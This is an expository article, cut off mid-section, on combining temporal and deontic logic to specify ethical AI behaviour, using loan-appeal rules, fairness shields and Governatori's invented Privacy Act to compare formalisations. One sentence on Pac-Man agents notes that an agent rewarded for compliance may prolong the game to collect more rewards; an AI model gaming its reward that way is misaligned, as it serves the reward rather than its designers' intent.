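# Combining temporal and deontic logic to specify the ethical behaviour of AI systems over time

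## Obligation, time and the runs of a system

Temporal logic deals with when statements are true: now, at the next moment, at some later moment, or always. The philosopher Arthur Prior gave it its modern form in the 1950s, and computer scientists took it up after Amir Pnueli proposed a version for reasoning about programs in 1977. Deontic logic deals with obligation, permission and prohibition, and became a field of its own with Georg Henrik von Wright's work in 1951. A specification of an AI system's ethical behaviour is a set of formulas that state what the system ought to do. It usually draws on both logics, because duties can persist, be met or be broken over time. For example, a lender may owe an applicant an answer for weeks, give it late, or never give it and owe her something else instead.

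### One decision and a whole run

An auditor can check a rule about one decision by looking at that decision, but a rule about a whole run of decisions is harder to check because the same decision can keep the rule on one day and break it on another. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) describes a website on which two companies, A and B, bid equal sums for advertising space. For each visitor, a program picks one company's advertisement with equal probability. No single pick is unfair. Suppose the site promises that A's share will stay between 40 and 60 per cent. By the binomial distribution, the share after ten visitors will fall outside that range by chance in about 34 per cent of runs. If 40 of the first hundred visitors have seen A's advertisement, picking B next brings A's share to 40 out of 101 and breaks the promise. If 50 of them had seen it, the same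 pick would keep the share within the range.

Fairness on average over many runs is also weaker than fairness in each run. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a company in a bilingual country that hires a customer service team one candidate at a time. The company wants the numbers of speakers of the two languages to differ by no more than 10% of the team. A hiring program could be balanced on average even if every team it produced was lopsided, half of them towards one language and half towards the other. The paper proposes a shield, a small program that observes each decision and overrides some of them. For a fixed number of decisions, the shield keeps the measured bias under the limit in every run.

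Besides averages, requirements on a whole run can concern order (this before that) or persistence (always, never). Temporal operators suit order and persistence much better than averages, since they have no arithmetic for running shares. Priya and Rao (2025), in *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, work with requirements of this sort, placing rules on the system as a whole, such as a ban on sensitive features in predictions, instead of judging its decisions one by one. Suppose a bank's software decides loan applications under three rules.

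1. The attribute rule: never use a protected attribute, such as sex or ethnic origin, in a decision.
2. The appeal rule: answer each appeal before the applicant's file closes.
3. The repair rule: if a decision used a protected attribute, decide the case again.

Inspecting a single decision can reveal a breach of the attribute rule, but it can never show that the system always follows the rule. For the appeal rule, even finding a breach requires checking at least two moments, when the appeal arrives and when the file is closed. The repair rule applies only after something has gone wrong.

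### States, runs and the temporal operators

A state records which basic statements are true at one moment. The loan system needs only five: *use* (the system uses a protected attribute), *appeal* (an appeal arrives), *answer* (the bank answers it), *closed* (the file is closed) and *redo* (the system decides the case again). A run, or trace, is an infinite sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, one for each moment. Real loan files come to an end, but *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) turns a finite execution into an infinite one by repeating its final state for ever. Each run here follows one file, with at most one appeal awaiting an answer at a time, which keeps the formulas short.

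The example run has three distinct states: an appeal arrives in s₀, the bank answers it in s₁, and the file is closed in s₂, which then repeats. The table gives the truth condition of each temporal operator and a value for each at s₀ of this run. The truth conditions are in line with those in *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (Governatori, 2014).

| Formula | True at moment i when | Example at s₀ |
|---|---|---|
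| Xp (next) | p is true at i + 1 | X *answer* is true, because of s₁ |
| ◇p (now or later) | p is true at some moment k ≥ i | ◇ *closed* is true, because of s₂ |
| □p (always from now on) | p is true at every moment k ≥ i | □¬*closed* is false, because of s₂ |
| p U q (strong until) | q is true at some k ≥ i, and p is true at every moment from i up to but not including k | ¬*closed* U *answer* is true: the answer comes in s₁, and the file is open in s₀ |
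| p W q (weak until) | p U q is true, or □p is true | ¬*closed* W *answer* is true, because the strong version is |

The future here includes the present moment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* (1999), this is the usual convention in computer science, while philosophers tend to prefer strict versions of "until" that exclude the present.

The strong and the weak "until" differ only when q never becomes true. In a run where the appeal arrives in s₀, nothing happens in any later state and the file stays open throughout, ¬*closed* U *answer* is false at s₀ and ¬*closed* W *answer* is true. A drafter who writes W where the rule needs U therefore allows the bank to ignore an appeal for ever, provided that it never closes the file. U also doesn't require p to be true at the moment when q becomes true, so a bank that answers the appeal and closes the file at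 the same moment satisfies ¬*closed* U *answer*. A strict reading of "before" would need ¬*closed* U (*answer* ∧ ¬*closed*).

Both □ and U can be unfolded one step at a time. The formula □p is equivalent to p ∧ X□p, and p U q is equivalent to q ∨ (p ∧ X(p U q)). By the second equivalence, if the answer has not come yet and the file is still open, the until-formula must hold at the next moment. A monitoring program can therefore check a run state by state without storing earlier states.

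### Several possible futures

Each moment on a run has exactly one future, but more than one course of events may be open while an appeal is waiting. Branching time represents these courses together as a tree. Each moment in the tree has a single past but may have several futures, and a complete path through the tree is one possible run. Saul Kripke suggested this picture to Prior in a letter of 1958. Prior then worked out two accounts of what "it will be the case" means on such a tree. The account he associated with Peirce requires the event to happen in every possible future. The account he associated with Ockham requires it to happen later on a particular path, which has to be chosen first.

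Computer scientists make the choice explicit with the path quantifiers A, meaning "on all futures", and E, meaning "on some future", starting from the present state. Suppose an appeal has just arrived and the tree forks. On one branch the bank answers at the next moment, and on the other it closes the file for good without answering. Then E◇ *answer* is true and A◇ *answer* is false. ◇ *answer* by itself has a truth value only relative to a branch. In computation tree logic, or CTL, each temporal operator comes directly after a path quantifier, as in A□ or E◇. The larger logic CTL* drops this restriction and includes linear temporal logic.

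Branching time lets one describe possibilities that nobody takes up. The formula A□(¬*closed* → E◇ *answer*) means that on all futures, for as long as the file is open, an answer remains possible. No formula about a single run can express this, because an answer that the bank could have given but did not give does not appear in the run. Priya and Rao nevertheless choose linear time, because it is simpler and because, in their view, obligations typically unfold along a single execution path. That choice is reasonable for a log of what a system did, but less suitable for asking whether the system could still have done its duty.

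### Obligation, permission and ideal worlds

Standard deontic logic adds the operator O, "it is obligatory that", to propositional logic. *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective* (Pigozzi and van der Torre, 2017) defines O through the ideal alternatives of a world. A world is a complete way things could be, and it is ideal when everyone in it obeys the norms in force. Op is true at a world w when p is true at every ideal alternative of w. Pp, "it is permitted that p", is true at w when p is true at one or more of them.

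Suppose a loan application has two ideal alternatives. The system does not use protected attributes in either, but it grants the loan in one and refuses it in the other. Then O¬*use* is true, granting and refusing are each permitted, and neither is obligatory.

The two operators are duals, meaning each can be defined from the other using negation. Pp is equivalent to ¬O¬p because p is true at some ideal world exactly when ¬p is not true at every ideal world. Prohibition does not require a separate operator, since "p is forbidden" is written O¬p.

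Whatever is obligatory is also permitted (Op → Pp). This principle, called axiom D, corresponds to a condition on models called seriality, which requires every world to have at least one ideal alternative. If Op is true at a world w, then p is true at all of w's ideal alternatives. Seriality guarantees that there is at least one, so Pp is true at w. Without seriality, a world may have no ideal alternatives, and any statement is then trivially true at all of them. At such a world, using a protected attribute and not using it would both be obligatory, and nothing would be permitted.

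Seriality is a substantive assumption about norms because axiom D, which is equivalent to ¬(Op ∧ O¬p), rules out conflicting obligations. If one regulator orders the bank to keep an applicant's data and another orders it to delete them, standard deontic logic cannot describe the bank's position consistently. It can represent only sets of rules that someone could obey all at once.

The last two principles of the system are the axiom O(p → q) → (Op → Oq) and the rule that if p is a theorem, so is Op. Together they make every logical consequence of what is obligatory also obligatory, which has some odd results. For example, a duty to answer an appeal implies a duty to answer it or shred it. This is a version of Ross's paradox, in which a duty to mail a letter implies a duty to mail it or burn it. Pigozzi and van der Torre report that most logicians attribute the oddity to the way "or" works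 in ordinary language. The original duty still holds, and shredding the appeal does not fulfil it.

The principle Op → p is deliberately omitted. The corresponding principle holds for necessity, since what is necessarily true is true, but Op → p fails for obligation, as does p → Pp. In the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), "Obligations can be violated, and impermissible things do happen." In a model, this means that a world need not be among its own ideal alternatives.

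### A run that breaks a rule

When time is added to deontic logic, each world becomes a whole run of the system. Priya and Rao evaluate each formula at a pair (t, w), where t is a moment and w is a world. Temporal operators move forward from t within w. The formula Oφ, meaning that φ is obligatory, is true at (t, w) when φ is true at (t, w′) for every world w′ that is ideal relative to w at t. Their models have a separate serial ideality relation for each moment, so the set of ideal runs may change over time.

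Consider a run in which the system uses a protected attribute once, in s₁, and never before or after. At s₀ the formula □¬*use* is false, and one lapse is enough to make it so. Let the ideal alternatives of this run be runs in which the system never uses the attribute. Then O□¬*use* is true at s₀, because □¬*use* is true at s₀ of every ideal run. The lapse in the actual run has no bearing on it. So the conjunction O□¬*use* ∧ ¬□¬*use* is true at s₀, and it marks a violation: a duty is in force and the run does not meet it. (The order of the operators matters, and □O¬*use* is a different formula.)

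For Governatori, the important difference between norms and other constraints is that violating a norm does not result in an inconsistency. If the rule is written only as □¬*use*, an auditor who asserts both the rule at s₀ and the lapse in s₁ contradicts herself and can draw no sensible conclusion from the two statements. If it is written as O□¬*use*, she can assert both and then ask what the bank owes the applicant.

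O□¬*use* can also be true of a run in which the system uses the attribute in every state, so a proof that the formula is true of a system does not show that the system complies. The conjunction that marks a violation also stops being true once the lapse is in the past. It is true at s₀ but false at s₂, because □¬*use* is true from s₂ on. Linear temporal logic in its usual form has no operators for the past, so if an old breach is to matter later, as it must for the repair rule, the later states have to include some record of it.

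### Safety and liveness

With O in front, the first two loan rules are:

- the attribute rule: O□¬*use*
- the appeal rule: O□(*appeal* → (¬*closed* U *answer*))

The content of the appeal rule has the same form as the textbook requirement that a program on a computer network must not mark a message as sent before it receives an acknowledgement. The repair rule is a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that arises because someone has broken another duty, and a formula of this form is not adequate for such obligations.

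Alpern and Schneider define a property as a set of runs, and distinguish two classes of property that help determine how much of a run one must see to know that it breaks a rule. A safety property is one for which every run outside the set has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into the set. Informally, a "bad thing" has happened and cannot be undone. A liveness property is one for which every finite sequence of states has at least one continuation inside the set, so the "good thing" can always still happen. Both definitions apply to the formula inside O. Whether the obligation itself exists depends on the ideal runs, so it cannot be determined from a log of the actual run.

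The formula □¬*use* is a safety property. Once the system uses a protected attribute, the run violates the formula, whatever happens later. A finite log can therefore refute the formula, but it cannot confirm it for a system that is still running.

The content of the appeal rule belongs to neither class. A run in which the file closes on an unanswered appeal has broken the rule for good at that moment, so the property is not liveness. A run in which the appeal waits for ever in an open file breaks the rule as well, yet each finite part of that run could still have ended with an answer, so the property is not safety. It is the combination of two simpler ones:

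- □(*appeal* → (¬*closed* W *answer*)), a safety property: the file never closes on an unanswered appeal.
- □(*appeal* → ◇ *answer*), a liveness property: every appeal receives an answer at some time.

Alpern and Schneider use "until" as an example of such a mixture, and they prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property Q, let S be the smallest safety property that contains it, and let L be the set of all runs except those in S but not in Q. The runs in both S and L are exactly those in Q. If L were not a liveness property, some finite beginning would have all its continuations in S but outside Q. Removing these continuations from S would leave a smaller safety property that still contained Q, contradicting the choice of S.

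The liveness half of the rule is troublesome for the bank's auditors because, while a file is open, an unanswered appeal in the log is compatible with the rule, however old the appeal is. This problem disappears if every file is certain to close one day, because the safety half then requires an answer by the closing date. A fixed deadline for answers also removes the problem.

The advertising example also has both kinds of requirement. Cano and colleagues treat keeping a running share within limits, after an initial period, as a safety requirement, and having the share converge to a target in the long run as a liveness requirement. Any finite record is compatible with the liveness requirement. A site could show company A's advertisement to nobody for a whole year, and A's share could still converge to one half.

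## Ethical rules written as temporal formulas without an obligation operator

The O in front of the loan rules does not affect whether a given run meets their content, so the simplest way to specify an ethical rule is to write it as a temporal formula without O. A run complies if it satisfies the formula. The attribute rule becomes □¬*use*, and a conditional rule of the form "if q, then p is obligatory" becomes □(q → p).

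One advantage of this method is that software for it already exists. A model checker is a program that determines whether every run of a finite model of a system satisfies a formula. Governatori suggests that the industrial success of model checking may explain why so many researchers use temporal logic for norms. In a survey for the Journal of Applied Logics' *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2018), Natasha Alechina, Brian Logan and Mehdi Dastani report that the time needed to check a formula of linear temporal logic (LTL) grows exponentially with the length of the formula but only linearly with the size of the system. This is tolerable when rules are short and systems are large. Engineers can also use the formula in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Neufeld,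 Bartocci and Ciabattoni, describes methods for finding the behaviour most likely to satisfy a given formula.

The other advantage is that a formula's truth conditions determine whether any complete run satisfies it. Auditors can still disagree about whether the formula captures the rule, and most criticism of the method is about that. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) describes LTL as ideal for straightforward safety constraints but less suited to legal or ethical norms. It also warns that translating a set of norms into LTL by hand may introduce mistakes.

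### A constant for violation

The repair rule needs a record of earlier breaches, but □¬*use* does not record them in the states of a run. It is common to add an atomic statement *viol*, which is true in a state where someone breaks a rule. The attribute rule then becomes □(*use* → *viol*). A drafter who prefers a positive constant can define *ethical* as ¬*viol* and write the equivalent formula □(*ethical* → ¬*use*).

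The device comes from the logicians Alan Ross Anderson and Stig Kanger, who independently reduced obligation to necessity in the 1950s. Since □ means "always" here, L stands for necessity. Kanger introduced a constant d, meaning "all normative demands are met", and defined Op as L(d → p), so that p is obligatory when meeting all the demands necessitates p. Anderson started from a constant s, which he first read as something like "the sanction has been invoked", and defined Op as L(¬p → s). If s is ¬d, the two definitions are equivalent. Kanger's version also needs the axiom that d is possible, and Anderson's needs the axiom that s is not necessary.

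This axiom plays the same role as seriality in standard deontic logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theorems of the reduced system that concern obligation alone are exactly those of standard deontic logic. The system also has theorems that connect obligation with possibility. One of them is "Kant's Law", that whatever is obligatory is possible. It holds because if d necessitates p and d is possible, then p is possible too.

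Philosophers have asked whether the reduction explains what an obligation is. The constant d seems to mean that everyone has fulfilled all their obligations, which would make the definition circular. A drafter only needs d to mark the right states, so she can set this objection aside, but she does have to decide what will replace necessity. Lp → Op is a theorem of the reduced system, so if L becomes "always on this run", whatever always happens on the run is obligatory. A bank that turned down every applicant from one district would then have a duty to turn them down. To avoid this, L has to cover other possible runs as well as the actual one. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) traces how later researchers carried Anderson's idea into dynamic logic, a logic of actions, and then into the branching-time logic CTL*.

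On a single run, *viol* is best understood as a label that the drafter defines. The definition has to run in both directions, as in □(*viol* ↔ *use*). The one-way formula □(*use* → *viol*) is true even of a run in which the system uses protected attributes every day, as long as *viol* is also true every day, so proving it is no evidence that the system complies. With the two-way definition, checking □¬*viol* amounts to checking □¬*use*, and other rules can mention *viol*. The Journal of Applied Logics survey gives the example of a library in which returning a book late counts as a violation, which leads to a fine.

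In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) apply Anderson's idea to agents that learn to play Pac-Man under added norms. For each norm, they write a formula that becomes true when the agent breaks it, such as ◇(q ∧ ¬p) for "p is obligatory when q", and they give the agent a numerical penalty for each breach. They penalise breaches instead of rewarding compliance because an agent also complies with a norm while the norm is not in force, so an agent rewarded for compliance may prolong the game just to collect more rewards.

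### The Privacy Act

Governatori argues that temporal logic may be unsuitable for real norms because of the way prohibitions, permissions and compensation interact. He invented a short Privacy Act, modelled on Australian privacy law:

- Section 1 forbids the collection of personal information, unless a court order authorises it.
- Section 2 makes it a defence against illegal collection to destroy the personal information before accessing it.
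- Section 3 forbids the collection of medical information, unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

Under the Act, no medical information counts as personal information. Suppose that an organisation without a court order collects both, then realises its mistake and destroys the personal information without having looked at it. Section 2 excuses the collection of the personal information, but the organisation never had permission to collect it. Section 3 therefore prohibited the organisation from collecting medical information, and the Act provides no defence for having done so.

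Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including corporate lawyers, high court judges and law professors, and all of them agreed that the medical collection was illegal. He calls this a "pseudo empirical" validation and adds that only a court or a body with authority to interpret such an act could confirm the reading. This informal poll about an invented statute supports a premise that his critics already accept, and it has no bearing on what LTL can express.

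Governatori translates the Act by treating a prohibition as a maintenance obligation, a duty whose content must hold at every moment while the duty is in force. "Collecting personal data is forbidden" becomes □¬*personal*. Permission is the dual of obligation, so "collecting personal data is permitted" becomes ¬□¬*personal*, which is equivalent to ◇*personal*. At this stage, he leaves open whether ◇ is an appropriate operator for permission.

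A direct translation causes two problems. First, if there is a court order, Section 1 yields both □¬*personal* and ◇*personal*, which contradict each other. Governatori removes the contradiction by writing the exception into the condition, so the prohibition becomes ¬*order* → □¬*personal*. Second, the defence in Section 2 applies when collection is forbidden and someone collects anyway. Translated literally, that condition is □¬*personal* ∧ *personal*, which can never be true because □ ("always from now on") includes the present.

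He therefore introduces a compensation operator, ⊗. The formula p ⊗ q is true if p is true at every moment from now on, or if p is false at some moment and q is true at that moment or later. In the usual notation, this is □p ∨ ◇(¬p ∧ ◇q). He uses *destroy* to mean that the personal data are destroyed before anyone accesses them, and arrives at four formulas.

| | Formula | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
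| N1 | ¬*order* → (¬*personal* ⊗ *destroy*) | Without an order, personal collection is forbidden, and destroying the data compensates for it |
| N2 | *order* → ◇*personal* | With an order, personal collection is permitted |
| N3 | □¬*personal* → □¬*medical* | If personal collection is forbidden, so is medical collection |
| N4 | ◇*personal* → ◇*medical* | If personal collection is permitted, so is medical collection |

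### Why the illegal run passes

In Governatori's run, there is never a court order. The organisation collects both kinds of data at t₁ and destroys the personal data at t₂. The four formulas evaluate as follows at t₁.

1. N1 is true. There is no order, so ¬*personal* ⊗ *destroy* has to hold. It does, because ¬*personal* is false at t₁ and *destroy* is true at t₂.
2. N2 is true because its condition, *order*, is false.
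3. N3 is true because its condition, □¬*personal*, is false: the organisation is collecting personal data at t₁.
4. N4 is true because ◇*personal* and ◇*medical* are both true at t₁.

If the organisation collects nothing more, the formulas are also true at every later moment. Under this method, the run therefore counts as compliant with the Act, even though collecting the medical information was illegal.

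The error begins in N3, whose condition should be true whenever the law forbids collecting personal data. Instead, □¬*personal* is true only when nobody ever collects it. The organisation makes this formula false by breaking the prohibition, so the ban on medical collection that depends on it no longer applies. N4 adds to the error because the illegal medical collection makes it true in this run. If the organisation had not collected medical data, ◇*medical* and therefore N4 would have been false, and the run would have violated the formulas even though the Act excuses it.

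Governatori and Hashmi (2015), in *No Time for Compliance*, extend the criticism to software that uses temporal logic to check whether business processes are lawful. Governatori concedes, however, that the paradox refutes only one formalisation and does not prove that LTL cannot represent the Act. He says one could list all the runs that break no norm and derive a specification from them, but he considers this useless because people would first have to work out which norms apply and when, and a system would always pass a specification derived from its own runs. He also defends ◇ as the natural choice for permission once □¬ stands for prohibition. He argues that if LTL cannot use ◇ this way, it does not support permissions at all, and most real legal norms need them.

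### Sorting the runs directly

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the fault lies in N1 to N4. To be permitted to do something is not the same as going to do it, so N2 and N4 have the wrong meaning from the start. They write one formula for each verdict that the Act allows:

- fully compliant: □(*order* ∨ (¬*order* ∧ ¬*personal* ∧ ¬*medical*))
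- weakly compliant: ◇(¬*order* ∧ *personal*) ∧ □((¬*order* ∧ *personal*) → ◇*destroy*) ∧ □(¬*order* → ¬*medical*)
- violating: ◇(¬*order* ∧ (*medical* ∨ (*personal* ∧ ¬◇*destroy*)))

A weakly compliant run contains at least one illegal collection of personal data, and the data is destroyed after every such collection. Each possible run satisfies exactly one of the three formulas. The table compares the results with N1 to N4 on the original run and three others.

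| Run | Under the Act | False at t₁ | Verdict by the formulas of Alechina and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No order; the organisation collects both kinds of data and then destroys the personal data | illegal | none | violating |
| No order; it collects only personal data and then destroys them | excused | N4 | weakly compliant |
| An order throughout; it collects nothing | legal | N2 | fully compliant |
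| An order from t₂ on; it collects both kinds of data at t₂ and keeps them | legal | N1 | fully compliant |

N1 to N4 give the wrong result in all four cases, while the three formulas give the right result. N1 fails in the last case because its condition concerns only the present moment, but ⊗ covers the whole future. A collection that is legal tomorrow therefore violates today's prohibition.

The formulas show that LTL can separate the legal runs from the illegal ones in this example. They also answer part of Governatori's objection to listing runs, because they come from the Act rather than from the runs of some system, so a system can violate them. His remark about human reasoning still applies. Section 3 makes collecting medical data depend on a permission, but none of the three formulas contains one. Alechina and colleagues worked out that an organisation has this permission exactly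 when it has a court order, and wrote *order* instead. If the legislature later allowed people to consent to the collection of their personal data, the drafter would also have to change the conditions on medical data, even though Section 3 had not changed.

Neufeld and colleagues explain the disagreement by distinguishing two meanings of "representing a norm". A formula can describe the runs that comply with an obligation, as □(q → p) does, or it can stand for the obligation itself. They prove that no LTL formula can do both. Suppose a formula means "p is obligatory when q" and is true on exactly the runs that comply. Its negation then means that p is not obligatory, which is a permission. Nobody can violate a permission, so every run complies with it. A run that complies with the obligation would therefore have to satisfy both the formula and its negation, which is impossible.

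The proof assumes that truth must match compliance for permissions as well as obligations. A defender of the simple method can reject this assumption, but can then no longer derive permissions by negating prohibitions. The formula ◇*personal* is the negation of □¬*personal*, so it is true on exactly the runs that break an unconditional ban on personal collection. N2 and N4 treat this description of a breach as a permission.

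Neufeld and colleagues also automate some of the human reasoning. A theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic, whose rules allow exceptions, works out what is obligatory in each combination of atomic statements. A combination that violates an obligation is a bad state, and the final formula requires the system to avoid all bad states. The number of combinations doubles with each new statement, from 16 for the four in the Privacy Act to 32 for five. Because the method considers each state separately, it would reject any unauthorised collection of personal data, even if the data were then destroyed. Its designers acknowledge that it has problems with duties that arise from a violation.

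### Conditional norms with deadlines

*Reasoning about Normative Update* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2013) proposed a different way to add norms to a temporal model before the paradox appeared. Each norm has a condition, a content, a deadline and a sanction. It comes into force when its condition becomes true and stays in force until someone obeys or violates it, even if the condition becomes false. An obligation to bring about p is violated if the deadline arrives before p becomes true, and a prohibition of p is violated if p becomes true before the deadline. The sanction becomes true in the state where the violation occurs. Some sanctions work like fines. A special sanction, used for norms that the system makes impossible to break, removes the whole run from the model.

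Whether a state violates a norm depends on the path that led to it, since the norm may have come into force long before. The definition therefore uses two operators for the past, X⁻¹ ("at the previous moment") and S ("since"). In the version that the Journal of Applied Logics survey gives, a state violates an obligation to bring about p when this formula is true there:

*deadline* ∧ ¬p ∧ (*cond* ∨ (X⁻¹(¬p ∧ ¬*deadline*) S (*cond* ∧ ¬p ∧ ¬*deadline*)))

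The formula is true when the deadline has arrived, p is false, and the duty either arises now or arose earlier, with neither p nor the deadline occurring in between. The 2013 formula lacks X⁻¹, so the part with S can never be true at the deadline. The formula therefore misses every duty that arose earlier, contrary to its accompanying explanation.

The 2013 paper has no operator for permission. The later survey by the same authors repeats the three formulas in reply to Governatori. It mentions conditional norms only in passing, saying that collecting personal data and then destroying them would be a small violation that deserves a small sanction.

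This suggestion can be worked out with three norms. The first prohibits collecting personal data, with a small fine for violations, and the second prohibits collecting medical data, with a large fine. Both have ¬*order* as their condition and *order* as their deadline. The third requires anyone who has illegally collected personal data to destroy them by a fixed date or before accessing them, whichever comes first, and violating it also carries a large fine. In Governatori's run, the organisation incurs the first two fines at t₁ and avoids the third by destroying the data at t₂.

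This gives the right result because a prohibition takes effect when its condition holds, whether or not anyone obeys it. The fines also distinguish an excused breach from an inexcusable one. But the condition of the medical norm is again ¬*order*, which the drafter has to derive from Section 3 herself. Conditional norms therefore solve the paradox but do not represent how one permission depends on another.

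### Prohibitions as facts of the state

A prohibition can also be one of the facts that a state records. Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic*, build a logic in which a state may contain O*p* or O¬*p* alongside ordinary facts such as *p*. Permission in this logic requires explicit evidence against a prohibition, which is more than the mere absence of one. Their own examples concern quarantine rules, but the Privacy Act fits the same pattern:

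- □(¬*order* → O¬*personal*)
- □(*order* → P*personal*)
- □(O¬*personal* → O¬*medical*)
- □(P*personal* → P*medical*)

At t₁ there is no court order, so O¬*personal* holds in that state, and it still holds when the organisation collects personal data. O¬*medical* follows. The organisation also collects medical data at t₁, so O¬*medical* ∧ *medical* is true and marks the violation. Destroying the personal data at t₂ does not change this violation. The conjunction O¬*personal* ∧ *personal* can also be true, unlike □¬*personal* ∧ *personal*. It can therefore trigger a duty to destroy the data without ⊗.

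Plain LTL can imitate this with extra atomic statements. Soldà and colleagues replace O*p* and O¬*p* with new atoms when they translate their rules for existing software. If *ban* means that collecting personal data is forbidden now, and *medban* means the same for medical data, the drafter writes □(*ban* ↔ ¬*order*) and □(*medban* ↔ *ban*). A run violates the medical prohibition if ◇(*medban* ∧ *medical*) is true. Replacing *medban* with its definition gives ◇(¬*order* ∧ *medical*), the condition that Alechina, Dastani and Logan found by hand. To allow collection by consent, the drafter changes only the first formula, to □(*ban* ↔ ¬(*order* ∨ *consent*)), and the rule for medical data changes accordingly.

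This reply answers the argument more fully than the others. It lets LTL represent permission as ¬*ban*, without using ◇, and it keeps the structure of Section 3. Its weakness is that LTL has no built-in rules relating the new atoms to each other. If one atom means that collecting any data is forbidden and another means that collecting medical data is forbidden, the second follows from the first only if the drafter adds a formula linking them, whereas in standard deontic logic it follows automatically.

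However, Governatori maintains that the paradox can easily be reproduced in standard deontic logic too. A run in which the organisation collects personal data illegally and then destroys them is still legal in a sense. If such runs count as legal, and an act is permitted when it occurs in at least one legal run, then illegal collection of personal data is permitted, and so is medical collection. He conjectures that every logic that defines permission this way has a similar problem. The argument depends on counting compensated runs as legal. If a world is ideal only when everyone in it obeys the norms, a world with an illegal collection is not ideal, even if the data are later destroyed, and the paradox does not arise. But then the organisation that destroys the data and the one that keeps them are both in non-ideal worlds, and standard deontic logic cannot rank one above the other.

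## Combining the two kinds of operator: order, models and exchange laws

The order of O and the temporal operators in a specification can change what is required. O□¬*use* is true when the bank has a duty now that its system never use a protected attribute from now on. □O¬*use* is true when, at every moment from now on, the bank has a duty that the system not use one at that moment. The English sentence "the system must never use a protected attribute" can mean either. The two formulas are certain to agree only if the same runs count as ideal now and later.

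### Runs and moments as a grid

In a combined model like that of Priya and Rao, each formula has a truth value at a pair (t, w), where t is a moment and w is a run. A relation Rₜ links w to the runs that are ideal relative to it at t, and Rₜ(w) is the set of these runs. Rₜ is serial, so this set is never empty. Oφ is true at (t, w) when φ is true at (t, v) for every run v in Rₜ(w), and Pφ is true at (t, w) when φ is true at (t, v) for at least one such v. The temporal operators keep their usual truth conditions along w, so Xφ is true at (t, w) when φ is true at (t + 1, w).

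The model can be pictured as a grid with a row for each run and a column for each moment. Temporal operators move to the right along a row, while O and P move between rows within a column. Evaluating OXp at (t, w) means going to each run in Rₜ(w) and then taking one step to the right. Evaluating XOp there means taking the step first and then going to each run in Rₜ₊₁(w). Both formulas depend on the value of p in column t + 1, but OXp uses the runs that are ideal at t, while XOp uses those that are ideal at t + 1.

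Priya and Rao place no condition on how Rₜ relates to Rₜ₊₁. (They give a truth condition for X but omit it from their grammar of formulas.) Logicians call such a free combination the fusion of the two logics. It suits Priya and Rao's wish to describe obligations that change as a system learns, but the duties at one moment have no consequences for the duties at the next. An auditor who knows that O□¬*use* is true at moment 0 cannot infer that O¬*use* is true at moment 1. A drafter who wants the whole ban to stay in force has to write □O□¬*use*, which implies both O□¬*use* and □O¬*use*.

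The other extreme is a product, in which a single relation R serves for every moment, so a run that is ideal relative to w at one moment is ideal relative to w at all of them. Brunel, Bodeveix and Filali (2006), in *A State/Event Temporal Deontic Logic*, developed a logic of nearly this kind for rules about access to shared computer resources. All the alternatives in one of their models pass through the same states and transitions, but they may differ in which statements and events are true there. R holds between whole alternatives and has no time index. Brunel and colleagues describe the logic as very close to a product, but not exactly one, because the events make its temporal part more complex than usual.

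### What each order means

The table gives a small model for each way two orders of the operators can differ in truth value. It describes each ideal run by the moments at which p is true on it. All the runs in a model have the same ideal runs at any given moment, so seriality is satisfied.

| True at moment 0 | False at moment 0 | Ideal runs | What the model describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| O□p | □Op | At moment 0: p always. From moment 1: p never. | A norm that is later repealed |
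| □Op | O□p | At even moments: p at even moments only. At odd moments: p at odd moments only. | A duty renewed at each moment but never owed as a whole |
| O◇p | ◇Op | At every moment, the same two runs: p at moment 0 only, and p at moment 1 only. | A duty to do something some day, when no particular day is obligatory |
| ◇Op | O◇p | At moment 0: p never. From moment 1: p always. | A duty that nobody has imposed yet |
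| P◇p | ◇Pp | At moment 0: p at moment 1 only. From moment 1: p never. | A permission withdrawn before anyone could use it |
| ◇Pp | P◇p | At moment 0: p never. From moment 1: p always. | A permission that nobody has granted yet |

The repealed norm could be a ban on using a protected attribute that a legislature lifts after one day. At moment 0 the ban covers the whole future, because the attribute is never used on the ideal run. At moment 1 a different run is ideal, and the duty no longer holds. The duty renewed at each moment could be an instruction that a regulator issues every morning and that binds the bank for that day only. The bank has a duty every day, but never one that covers the following day.

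The ideal runs stay the same in only one of the six cases, the duty to act some day. Let p be *answer*. Each of the two ideal runs contains an answer, so O◇*answer* is true at moment 0. The two runs never have an answer at the same moment, so O*answer* is false throughout. The same model separates P□ from □P. At each moment at least one ideal run has no answer, so the bank may leave the appeal unanswered then, and □P¬*answer* is true at moment 0. But the bank may not leave the appeal unanswered for ever, because each ideal run contains an answer, so P□¬*answer* is false.

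This last difference affects a policy that Brunel and colleagues formalise, which permits a user to use a resource "for 5 time units continuously". Their formula requires P*use* to be true at every moment of the period after the user gains access, so the order is □P. This formula can be true even if the user never holds the resource for two moments in a row on any ideal run. The policy's wording seems to require P□, which is true only if there is an ideal run with uninterrupted use.

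### The two exchange laws

Two laws about X determine which of these cases a logic allows. The law OXp → XOp, called no-forgetting, means that a duty today about tomorrow will still be a duty tomorrow. The law XOp → OXp, called no-learning, means that any duty in force tomorrow is already owed today. The names come from the logic of knowledge, where "the agent knows that" takes the place of O.

Each law corresponds to a condition on the ideal runs. A law holds in a grid if it is true at every moment of every run, whatever truth values p has.

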